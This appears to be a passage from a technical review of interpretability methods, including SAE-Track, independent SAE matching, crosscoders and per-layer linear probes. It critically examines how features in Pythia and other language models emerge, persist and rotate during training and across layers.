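Xu and colleagues also ran SAE-Track backwards, from the final SAE toward step 0, and found similar curves. This is evidence against one possible artifact, in which early features fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. It does not rule out false persistence, because neighboring SAEs share weights in both directions. The general pattern also appeared in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and in two GPT-2 models.

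### Life histories from independent dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained independent TopK SAEs with k = 32 at four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using checkpoints from steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They counted a latent as alive if it fired on at least 0.5% of 20,000 sample tokens, which excludes any category covering fewer than 100 of them. They matched latents between neighboring checkpoints with the Hungarian algorithm, using firing correlation and a cutoff of 0.5.

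Each SAE was trained on at most 256,000 activations, about five for every latent in the 160M model's dictionaries of 49,152. Ghosh's smallest budget was about twenty times larger and still left most latents unmatched. *How Small Can We Go?* also found that more latents become stable across seeds as the training budget grows. Many of the births and deaths that Stecher and colleagues recorded may therefore come from the SAEs rather than from changes in the model.

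They report that births per training step fell about fortyfold over the first 1% of training and another tenfold afterwards. There is no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so the data can show only a difference between that period and later ones, not a decline within it. The intervals also differ greatly in length, so even if every pair of SAEs differed in the same number of latents, births per step would fall ninefold from the first interval to the second, which lasts 9,000 steps, and fortyfold by the time the intervals reach 40,000 steps.

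The raw totals, which are not divided by the number of steps, are better evidence. Stecher and colleagues count each birth once for every sample token on which the new latent fires. For Pythia-160M, this total falls eightfold, from 1.29 million between steps 0 and 1,000 to 0.15 million between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For Pythia-410M, it falls fivefold. Early turnover therefore seems to be higher, but it is more replacement than growth, since the number of active latents in the 160M model fell slightly, from 3,327 at step 0 to 3,198 at step 1,000.

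### About fifty persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues call a latent persistent if an unbroken chain of matches links it across at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent latents in the 160M model and 49 in the 410M model. At step 1,000, 37 of the 51 (73%) and 29 of the 49 (59%) already existed, while the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end.

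The definition favors latents that appear early, because one that first appears after step 40,000 cannot last for four checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues required latents to last for five checkpoints, the share that had appeared by step 1,000 rose to 86%, and with six it reached 100%. The 100% follows from the definition, since a latent present at all six checkpoints must exist at step 1,000, but the researchers see the increase as a sign that the early group is robust.

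The number 51 is also hard to reconcile with another result. Among the quarter of latents with the most varied firing at step 1,000, 43% survived to the end in the 160M model, compared with 0.6% of the least varied quarter. That 43% would be about 340 latents, all of which should meet the stated definition. One appendix passage mentions further criteria, including being among the broadest latents, which may explain the gap. If so, the group of about 50 was selected from a larger set of persistent latents.

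Repeating the analysis with other seeds changed the number of persistent latents by at most 12%. This supports the count but doesn't show that the same latents reappear. Matching latents between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would test that directly.

How broadly a latent fires at step 1,000 partly predicts whether it will persist. A classifier using six properties of a latent's firing ranked a latent that later persisted above one that did not 80% of the time at 160M and 83% at 410M. But because persistent latents are rare, only four of its top 37 candidates in the 160M model were correct. Broad latents may also be easier to match across checkpoints, because their correlations are based on more tokens.

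Stecher and colleagues also linked each broad latent to narrower ones in higher layers that fire mostly on the same tokens. The network reachable from the persistent latents through these links grew from 31% of active latents at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training in the 160M model, and from 23% to 53% in the 410M model. But about half of the growth in the 160M model came from a fall in the total number of active latents. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the network's share rose from 45% to 62%, while the number of latents in it barely changed (1,396 and 1,415). The total fell mainly because active latents in layer 11 dropped from 612 to 39.

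That collapse shows how hard it is to interpret the death of latents. The model's layer 11 activations narrowed to about 13 effective dimensions by the end of training, but its loss kept improving. Replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with a constant average, and ten times as much SAE training did not bring the latents back. Because the SAE failed, the disappearance of hundreds of latents does not show whether the model lost the corresponding categories.

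### Firing patterns settle before directions

By step 1,000, the persistent latents' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to their final directions. This difference arises partly because Stecher and colleagues selected these latents for stable firing from checkpoint to checkpoint and did not require stable directions.

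SAE-Track supports the same conclusion despite having the opposite bias. Its warm starts encourage directions to stay the same, yet Xu and colleagues saw them move after the features' meanings had settled. Crosscoders, which share one dictionary across checkpoints, also show directions changing sharply near step 1,000. A feature's direction can therefore probably change while it keeps firing on the same inputs, although the size of this effect is uncertain. For probes, this would mean that a direction fitted at one checkpoint can stop working at another even when the category keeps the same members.

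### What it costs to remove the persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the persistent latents affect the model's predictions by removing all of them from the four layers at once and measuring the increase in next-token loss. They did the same for two groups of about equal size: broad latents that had not persisted, and narrow latents at the bottom of the hierarchy. The brackets give 95% intervals.

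| Latents removed | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 [0.51, 1.26] | +0.52 [0.48, 0.56] |
| Broad, not persistent | +0.57 [0.27, 0.90] | +0.14 [0.12, 0.17] |
| Narrow | −0.01 [−0.17, 0.12] | +0.24 [0.23, 0.26] |

An increase of 0.90 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 2.5 times lower. In the smaller 160M model, however, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent broad latents overlap widely. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for their difference of 0.33 would be roughly −0.16 to 0.82. A paired comparison could be more precise because both groups used the same text, but these figures alone do not establish that persistence matters at this size.

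The 410M result is much clearer, and the gap between persistent and non-persistent broad latents reappeared with every seed tested. But removing narrow latents at 410M hurt the model more than removing non-persistent broad ones, so breadth alone does not make a latent important. Stecher and colleagues also say that persistent latents matter about 91 times as much as narrow ones at 160M. That ratio is unstable because its denominator is an effect of about −0.01 whose interval includes zero. The ratio at 410M is 2.2.

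Another experiment kept the persistent latents but gave them their decoder directions from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats at 160M and 0.61 at 410M, slightly more than when the latents were missing, so the old directions no longer work in the final model. Stecher and colleagues conclude that most of the latents' importance comes from the later adjustment of their directions. But the experiment does not measure how much that adjustment contributed, because a random direction might raise the loss just as much.

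Some persistent latents in the 160M model respond to recognizable categories, such as legal boilerplate in layer 5 and sentence openings like "Although" and "However" in layer 8. Others respond to fragments of characters or to the symbol that replaces unreadable text. Removing the 19 latents with unclear or technical labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55). Removing the 32 with clear labels as a group had no measurable effect on prediction, with a change in loss of 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17).

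## Following features with one dictionary shared by all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. Latent 500 is therefore the same latent at every checkpoint, and there is no need to match latents between checkpoints. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the method as a way to compare layers and models. Two later studies applied it to the checkpoints of a training run.

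### One set of latents, many decoders

Let aₜ(x) be the model's activation for token x at checkpoint t. A crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σₜ W_enc,t aₜ(x) + b_enc) and âₜ(x) = W_dec,t f(x) + b_dec,t.

Each checkpoint has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs, and σ sets most of the totals to zero, leaving one list of latent strengths for the token. Each checkpoint's own decoder then reconstructs that checkpoint's activation from the list.

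Suppose a "plural noun" latent receives a score of 0.2 from an early checkpoint and 1.8 from a late one, and its constant is −0.5. These add up to a strength of 1.5, which is used at both checkpoints. The decoder vector differs between them. If it has length 0.1 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one, the latent adds a vector of length 0.15 to the early reconstruction and 1.5 to the late one. In this basic form, the length and direction of a latent's decoder vector can change during training, but the tokens it fires on cannot, so a category that gains or loses members needs a second latent.

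Training minimizes

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ,ₜ‖),

where dᵢ,ₜ is the decoder vector of latent i at checkpoint t, and Ω is an increasing function. The simplest choice leaves the product as it is, which gives an L1 penalty. Without the factor ‖dᵢ,ₜ‖, the crosscoder could escape the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the decoder vectors very long.

### The decoder norm as a strength curve

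This penalty is also why a decoder vector's length, or norm, can show how strong a feature is at each checkpoint. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and its feature adds a vector of length s to the activation at some checkpoint. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, a decoder vector of length n in the right direction gives a loss of (s − n)² + λn. The loss is lowest at n = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, true strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 give norms of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.8. The norm therefore rises as the feature strengthens, but it is too low whenever the feature is present and stays at zero while the feature is weakest.

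Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, reduced this shrinkage with a penalty that levels off for strong contributions. In their method, a latent fires at a checkpoint only if its score times its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold, so it can be inactive at one checkpoint and active at another. Because of this design, absent features keep a small positive norm instead of reaching zero.

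They tested the norm against linear probes. For each of a crosscoder's 6,144 latents, they trained a separate probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent fires. If the norm measures strength, the probe's error should be low where the norm is high. The correlation between the two averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents. So for most latents, the norm curve is a good proxy for how well a linear probe can predict the latent's firing at each checkpoint. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test does not show that a latent matches a category people would recognize.

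Only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful, not its height. *Learning to Read Out* points out that multiplying a latent's strengths by 10 and dividing all its decoder vectors by 10 leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A cutoff such as "norm above 0.3" therefore makes sense only after dividing each curve by its maximum.

### Old features and new ones

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents and about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, thirty times as many weights as the model itself. Although each crosscoder covers all 32 checkpoints, it reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

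Most latents followed one of two patterns. Initialization features were present at step 0, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded. They were mainly single-token features, a kind that SAEs also find in random models. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times afterwards. Some rose abruptly and others gradually.

Ge and colleagues report that most emergent features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Studies that match features between independent SAEs found heavy turnover, and the contrast suggests that much of it came from the matching.

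The two patterns reappeared in Pythia-160M models trained from two other random seeds, with a different text collection for the crosscoder, and with only 16 checkpoints. They also appeared in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, though its initialization features peaked later. This happened because the vectors that encode word position were very large at first, and Ge and colleagues scale all checkpoints to the same average activation size. With this scaling, a feature's curve can rise because something else in the activation has shrunk.

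### The turn at step 1,000

Decoder directions also changed around step 1,000, and a feature's directions before and after that point were nearly orthogonal on average. The directions then rotated slowly, and the final one still resembled the one from just after the change. The crosscoder's decoders were initialized identically for all checkpoints, so the difference does not come from separate random initializations.

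However, Ge and colleagues calculated this average for emergent features, which barely exist before step 1,000. A decoder vector with a norm of almost zero has no meaningful direction, so one would expect near-orthogonality even if no established feature had turned. Initialization features would be a better test, because they have substantial norms before and after the turn.

*Learning to Read Out* avoids this problem and finds a change at nearly the same time, in a different part of the model. It fitted crosscoders to the model's output vectors, the unembeddings, instead of to activations. Its measure of rotation gives little weight to features with a short decoder vector at either of two neighboring checkpoints. This measure is combined with five others, including changes in norm and in firing, to locate the period of greatest reorganization. That period was steps 512 to 1,600 in all three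 Pythia models tested, and 20 of 21 dictionaries with different settings gave the same result. By a measure that uses no dictionary, the largest movement came slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

The turn is therefore probably real in Pythia, but it need not happen near step 1,000 in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, the same score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, and that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The Pythia window also contains step 1,430, where the learning rate finishes its initial rise, called warmup. To look for a cause, the researchers trained small models with 31 million parameters. With the unembedding's learning rate at a quarter of its normal value, the median feature peaked at step 128. The peak moved to step 64 at the normal rate and to step 32 at four times the normal rate. Halving the warmup period had no effect. At least for output vectors,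 then, the timing of a change depends partly on the training settings and not only on how difficult the material is to learn.

### Whether complex features come later

Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features, based on the passages that activated them most. A score of 1 meant a single word, 2 meant synonyms or words of one class, and 3 meant phrases, categories and sentence structures. More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309. With 100 features, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.12 to 0.48. The relationship is probably real, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when features peak.

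Classifying features with simple rules showed a clearer order of emergence in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which fire on whatever follows a particular word, arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which fire when a word reappears and help the model predict the same continuation as before, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did context-sensitive features, which fire densely within particular kinds of passage. Induction is known to rely on information about previous tokens, which is consistent with previous-token features arising before induction features.

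### From plural nouns to correct verbs

A feature can be readable without affecting what the model does. Ge and colleagues looked for features that matter for subject–verb agreement, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They paired each sentence with a version in which the subject had the other number, and measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb to the wrong one. A feature's attribution score is

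[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ,

where x is the original sentence, x̃ is the altered one and m is the preference for the right verb. If a latent has strength 2 on the plural sentence and 0 on the singular one, and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the preference, its score is 0.6. To make the estimate more reliable, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the two sentences.

The top features in Pythia-160M included two for plural nouns, one of them specialized in plural subjects. Others marked the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase. The plural-noun features appeared before the phrase features, whose largest contributor changed several times during training. The model thus seems to have learned the plural category before learning to carry it across intervening words.

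Removing the top few tens of features destroyed the model's preference for the right verb, while keeping only those features largely preserved it. Removing or keeping the same number of random features had far less effect. These results held at checkpoints throughout training and for several kinds of agreement sentence. In a task where the model must name the recipient of a gift, removing the top features also reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

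### Word frequencies first

If most features begin near step 1,000, something else must explain the steep fall in loss before then. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how common each word is and how often each word follows another, and only then builds features. They call these the statistical learning phase and the feature learning phase.

Their main evidence is a comparison of the model's predictions with real frequencies over 10 million tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They calculated it for single words and for words given the previous word, and both values fell quickly to low levels early in training. Over the same period, the loss approached the entropy of these distributions, the lowest loss a model can reach from frequencies alone. For example, if a language had two words that made up 75% and 25%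 of the text, a model that knew only these proportions could not reach a loss below 0.56 nats.

A second measurement concerns how much features interfere with one another. Ge and colleagues give each feature a dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where d̂ᵢ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. Two perpendicular features of length 1 have a dimensionality of 1 each. If they point in the same direction, each has 1/2, because they share a single dimension. The total over all features fell before the turning point and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues read this as initialization features being squeezed together to make room for emergent ones.

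The first half of the account is well supported, but the boundary between the phases is less sharp than their names suggest, because a model can learn categories by learning which words follow which. *Learning to Read Out* fitted linear probes to Pythia-160M's output vectors for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 87% by the end of training. All 35 categories were readable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-410M, probes for part of speech also improved fastest early, just before step 500. Many word categories therefore form during the statistical phase. The features that begin to form near step 1,000 may be mostly ones that depend on context.

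### Which checkpoint a feature matters to

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, but selected latents by their effect on agreement. It selected checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed markedly. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000). Accuracy rose from near chance at the first checkpoint to above 90% at the third.

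Their measure starts from a latent's indirect effect, how much the model's preference for the wrong verb grows when the latent is set to zero. Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2 after "The octopi". The log-ratio of wrong to right is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.1. If removing a latent makes both probabilities 0.4, the log-ratio rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. In practice, Bayazit and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients. The Relative Indirect Effect divides the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute effects at all the checkpoints.

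One latent that fires on the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", has the values [0.53, 0.33, 0.15]. Of its total effect on agreement, 53% falls at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion, so it matters less at each later checkpoint. These values don't show how large the effects are, since effects of 0.053, 0.033 and 0.015 would give the same shares. They also don't show the effects' signs, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks shared between them.

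| What the latent fires on (Pythia-1B) | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detectors of particular word pieces to grammatical classes. The annotators did not see the scores while describing the latents, which guards against labels chosen to fit the conclusion. But the sample is small. It includes only the ten most important latents per checkpoint, and many of these had no clear meaning. There are also exceptions to the progression, such as a latent for regular plural nouns referring to groups of people, which belongs entirely to the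 earlier checkpoint in the crosscoder that compares 1 billion with 4 billion tokens. The model was evidently using some categories by step 512, alongside the word-piece detectors.

Results for the multilingual model BLOOM-1B are similarly mixed. Several early latents respond to one language, such as one for the French word "et". By the end of training, the top latents for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlap more. But a latent for plural nouns in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi, is already active at the earliest of the three checkpoints compared and later matters little.

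To check these measures, Bayazit and colleagues removed the top latents one at a time and compared the damage at neighboring checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the Relative Indirect Effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. The correlation with the Relative Indirect Effect mainly confirms that the gradient estimates are accurate, because that measure was designed to approximate this experiment. The correlation with the decoder norm is more informative about crosscoders, and it fell to 0.316 for one kind of sentence in the comparison between 128 million and 1 billion tokens. A feature's strength in the activations can therefore be a poor guide to its importance for a task, especially early in training.

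### Shared features that look new

A latent with a decoder norm near zero at early checkpoints looks like a feature the model has yet to learn. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that an L1 penalty can produce this pattern even when the feature is present all along. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version and found two causes.

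Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in one model and the penalty pushes its decoder vector there to zero. In the earlier calculation with λ = 0.4, a feature of true strength 0.1 gets a decoder norm of 0. Across checkpoints, this would make a gradual rise in a feature's strength look later and more abrupt than it was.

In latent decoupling, separate latents represent the same concept in the two models. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to both. One shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and so do two latents that each serve one model, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. A BatchTopK crosscoder does favor it, because it limits how many latents can fire, and the two separate latents can count as two toward that limit instead of one.

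To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take a latent that seems to exist only in the chat model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β = argmin Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖².

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They then repeat the calculation on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct to detect shrinkage, and on the reconstruction to detect decoupling.

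Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few words of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

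These experiments did not involve pretraining checkpoints, but they are directly relevant to Bayazit's study, which uses an L1 penalty. Some latents that seem to matter only at 4 billion or 286 billion tokens may represent categories that the model already had. The study's Relative Indirect Effect cannot rule this out, because removing a latent whose decoder vector is zero changes nothing.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and miss features that exist in only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, generated artificial activations for two models from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later in their own training than the shared ones, and small dictionaries missed many of them. Reserving some latents for each model recovered more exclusive concepts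 but also produced more false alarms. This method is hard to apply to a training run because two models need only three groups of latents, one shared and one for each model, whereas a feature could have 528 different unbroken lifetimes across 32 checkpoints. A feature that exists only briefly, say between steps 16 and 128, may be missing from the dictionary.

Latents that really are exclusive can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to fire often and on several unrelated things. A latent confined to one stage of training is therefore a weaker candidate for a category than its neat norm curve suggests.

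### One concept in several latents

Ge and colleagues considered two ways their crosscoders might fail. A crosscoder might merge unrelated features from different checkpoints into one latent, but that latent would fire at the wrong times and harm the reconstruction. It would also have mixed meanings, and they found no such latents. A crosscoder might also split one feature across several latents, which would waste space in the dictionary.

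Some concepts were still split across several latents. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, three latents fire on long passages with repeated text, but each does so during a separate period of training, appearing and vanishing abruptly. At nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one latent represented this concept. Larger dictionaries used more latents for it over the whole run. A researcher who saw only one of the three curves would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the concept and then lost it.

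Ge's penalty formula helps to explain the splitting. It sums a separate term for each latent at each checkpoint, so dividing a feature between an early latent and a late one doesn't increase the penalty. Only the limited number of latents discourages splitting, and a larger dictionary discourages it less. Ge and colleagues add that the three latents fire on slightly different tokens, so the concept itself may have become more refined. They consider splitting rare and saw it mainly among latents that fire often. Before treating a feature as new or lost, one can search the dictionary for other latents that point in a similar direction at neighboring checkpoints.

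### Looking back from the last checkpoint

Fitting an SAE only to the finished model and applying it to earlier checkpoints would take less compute. *Learning to Read Out* tried this on the output vectors of Pythia-160M. The SAE reconstructed the final checkpoint's vectors well but failed on those from early checkpoints. A shared dictionary of the same size worked for both, with 2% to 3.5% of its latents active per token. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint reconstructed the vectors about as well or slightly better, but needed 11% to 14% of their latents active per token.

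This experiment used weights, not activations, but the same problem should arise wherever directions rotate. A latent from the last checkpoint detects its category along the final direction. If the category was readable earlier in another direction, the latent will fail to detect it there, and the category will appear to emerge only when the two directions align.

For the same reason, Latent Scaling needs care when applied to pretraining checkpoints. It tests for a feature in one model using the feature's direction in the other, so a low ratio between checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 could mean either that the feature was absent or that it had a different direction. Training a new probe at each checkpoint, as Ge and colleagues did to validate the norm, can distinguish the two cases because each probe can find a new direction.

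Another useful check is to change the dictionary's settings, which greatly altered the measured shares of features in *Learning to Read Out*. In Pythia-160M, the share that persisted throughout training rose from 1% to 83% as the sparsity penalty increased. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features appeared early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did so when the dictionary left out the checkpoints before step 256. The reorganization window hardly moved, so crosscoders seem better at dating a broad change than at counting how many features survive it.

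The researchers also tested the crosscoder on checkpoints left out of its training, by interpolating between the encoders and decoders of neighboring checkpoints. With a smaller Pythia-160M dictionary, the explained variance for all eight held-out checkpoints was within about one percentage point of that for the fitted checkpoints. But the earliest held-out checkpoint was step 10,000, so the test does not cover the period around step 1,000, where interpolation would be hardest.

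## Finding the layers at which a category is readable

Within a single checkpoint, readability also varies with depth. A category that no probe can find in a token's vector after the second layer may be easy to find after the tenth. Researchers study this by fitting a probe at each layer and comparing the scores. A high score at a layer does not mean that this layer made the category readable, since an earlier one may have done so.

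### One probe per layer

The procedure resembles the one for checkpoints, with a separate linear probe for each layer of one model. All the probes get the same training examples, test examples and number of training steps.

Comparisons between layers can still favor those with longer activations. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) observed that activations in Gemma 2 grow longer with depth. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, and a probe on longer activations can produce the same output with smaller weights, so the penalty affects it less. Rescaling every layer's activations to the same average length removes this advantage.

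The curve of probe scores by layer should start at the embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before any layer has added to it. A probe there can use only the token's identity, so the gain over its score at later layers shows what the layers contribute. Selectivity is a better measure than raw accuracy because a probe's ability to memorize words varies with depth. Hewitt and Liang found such a difference between the two ELMo layers they probed.

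An untrained model is another useful baseline. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) probed a transformer trained on arithmetic for the intermediate results of one possible method. The power Bᴰ was most readable at layer 0 (R² = 1.00) and the quotient N/Bᴰ at layer 2 (R² = 0.96), which is the order in which the method would calculate them. But probes also recovered much of this information from untrained networks with the same architecture, so the order is weak evidence that the model calculates in these steps.

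Researchers also have to choose a token position. These models read from left to right, so in "the bank of the river", the activation at "bank" contains nothing about "river". A probe for landforms might fail at "bank" in every layer and succeed at the end of the phrase. Many of the names Sakata and colleagues studied have several tokens, and the researchers used the last token of the name to be classified. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used the last token of the whole text. Attention has to bring information there from earlier tokens, so a category may become readable at a later layer there than at the word that reveals it.

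The embedding baseline is also less useful at the end of a text. If every text ends with a period, a probe on that token's embedding can do no better than chance, even when a single earlier word is enough to identify the category. A classifier that uses all the words but ignores their order, like the one Reblitz-Richardson used, is then a better baseline.

### What earlier layers leave behind

Each layer adds to the residual stream, which Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, write as

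h_L = h₀ + Σ f_l(h_{l−1}),

where h₀ is the token's embedding and f_l is what layer l adds. An earlier term stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. If layer 3 marks a token as a plural noun, a probe may still find the mark at layer 10, even if no layer in between has used it.

Accuracy can even rise when later layers compute nothing more about the category. Suppose that, along some direction, words in a category score 1 on average and other words score −1, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff at zero then classifies 84% of words correctly. If a later layer halves the standard deviation, accuracy rises to 98%, although the gap between the averages is the same.

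Cosine similarity is a common way to compare activations across layers, but a few coordinates of the residual stream often have much larger values than the rest and can dominate the result. Suppose two vectors both have a value of 100 in one coordinate, and their other 1,000 coordinates are each randomly 1 or −1. Their dot product is about 10,000 and each has a squared length of 11,000, so their cosine is about 0.91, even though 1,000 of the 1,001 coordinates are unrelated. Subtracting the average activation helps if the large coordinate is nearly constant. Otherwise, researchers can rescale the coordinates or leave the large ones out.

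### First readable, most readable and computed

We can ask three separate questions about a layer curve: where a category is first readable, where it is most readable, and where the model computes it. Suppose probes for "place name" in a 12-layer model have the following accuracies on ambiguous words such as "Jordan", where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
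|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 63 | 71 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 87 | 80 |

With a threshold of 70%, the category is first readable at layer 2. It is most readable at layer 9. Readability rises most steeply at layer 6, which suggests that the model does much of the computation there, but the curve alone is not enough to establish this.

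To test how much each layer contributes to a category, researchers have to intervene in the model. Suppose the category is most readable at layer 9, with an accuracy of 92%. If deleting what layer 6 adds lowers that accuracy to 77%, while deleting what layer 9 adds lowers it only to 91%, then layer 6 contributes far more to the category than layer 9 does.

Zeng and colleagues use gradients to find, for each token, the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the next word. Their score estimates the effect of setting a layer's whole activation to zero, which would also remove everything earlier layers had added. The score therefore identifies an activation the prediction depends on, but the model may have computed the information in an earlier layer.

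### The older picture of depth

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues likened BERT to a pipeline, with syntax most readable in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. Other researchers placed word form before both. According to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and colleagues were the first to point out, in 2021, that features learned without labels show a similar progression from low-level to high-level patterns. In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed the term "concept depth". They ranked tasks from factual through emotional to inferential, and found that harder tasks generally needed deeper layers.

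More recent work complicates the idea that each category has its own place in such an order. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how well seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and moral valence, separated at each layer of 35 models. Many of the separation curves had several peaks, so reporting only the best layer would leave out part of how a concept develops across layers. Henry's method counts even slight rises as regions of interest and scores their strength without excluding weak ones, so some of the weaker regions may be noise. The experiments did not support Henry's prediction that interventions would work best in the middle of a region.

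### Four concepts in two models

Palit and colleagues probed Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). For each concept, they used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts and held out a fifth for testing. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation of the negative texts from that of the positive ones to get a direction. They defined the "belief layer" as the one where the positive texts' average score along this direction rose most steeply, and required accuracy there to be within a few points of its peak.

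| Concept | Texts compared | Gemma-2-2B: layer (accuracy) | Llama-3.2-1B: layer (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | True and false statements | 14 (88.2%) | 1 (55.2%) |
| Reasoning | Multi-step and single-fact questions | 15 (87.6%) | 9 (76.5%) |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 21 (80.1%) | 15 (63.0%) |
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and cleaned-up versions | 22 (90.0%) | 14 (90.9%) |

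In Gemma, accuracy for truthfulness rises most steeply in the middle layers, while accuracy for sentiment and toxicity does so later. Reasoning comes before sentiment in both Gemma and Llama, which does not fit a simple progression from emotional to inferential tasks. The mid-network result for truthfulness comes from Gemma alone. In Llama, accuracy at the layer identified for truthfulness is barely better than guessing, so that layer's position means little.

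Belief layers also don't show where a concept is first readable. Toxicity was readable from early layers in both models, before layer 22. In Gemma, most of the signal came from two layer 0 features, one for insults about mental capacity and one for expletives and slurs. The cleaned-up sentences keep the topic but replace the offensive wording, so vocabulary alone is often enough to identify the label.

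The steep rise is also ambiguous. The score is a dot product, so it grows when activations become longer, as they do in Gemma 2. It also averages only the positive texts, so it rises even if positive and negative texts both score higher. A better measure would be the gap between the positive and negative averages, divided by the spread within each group.

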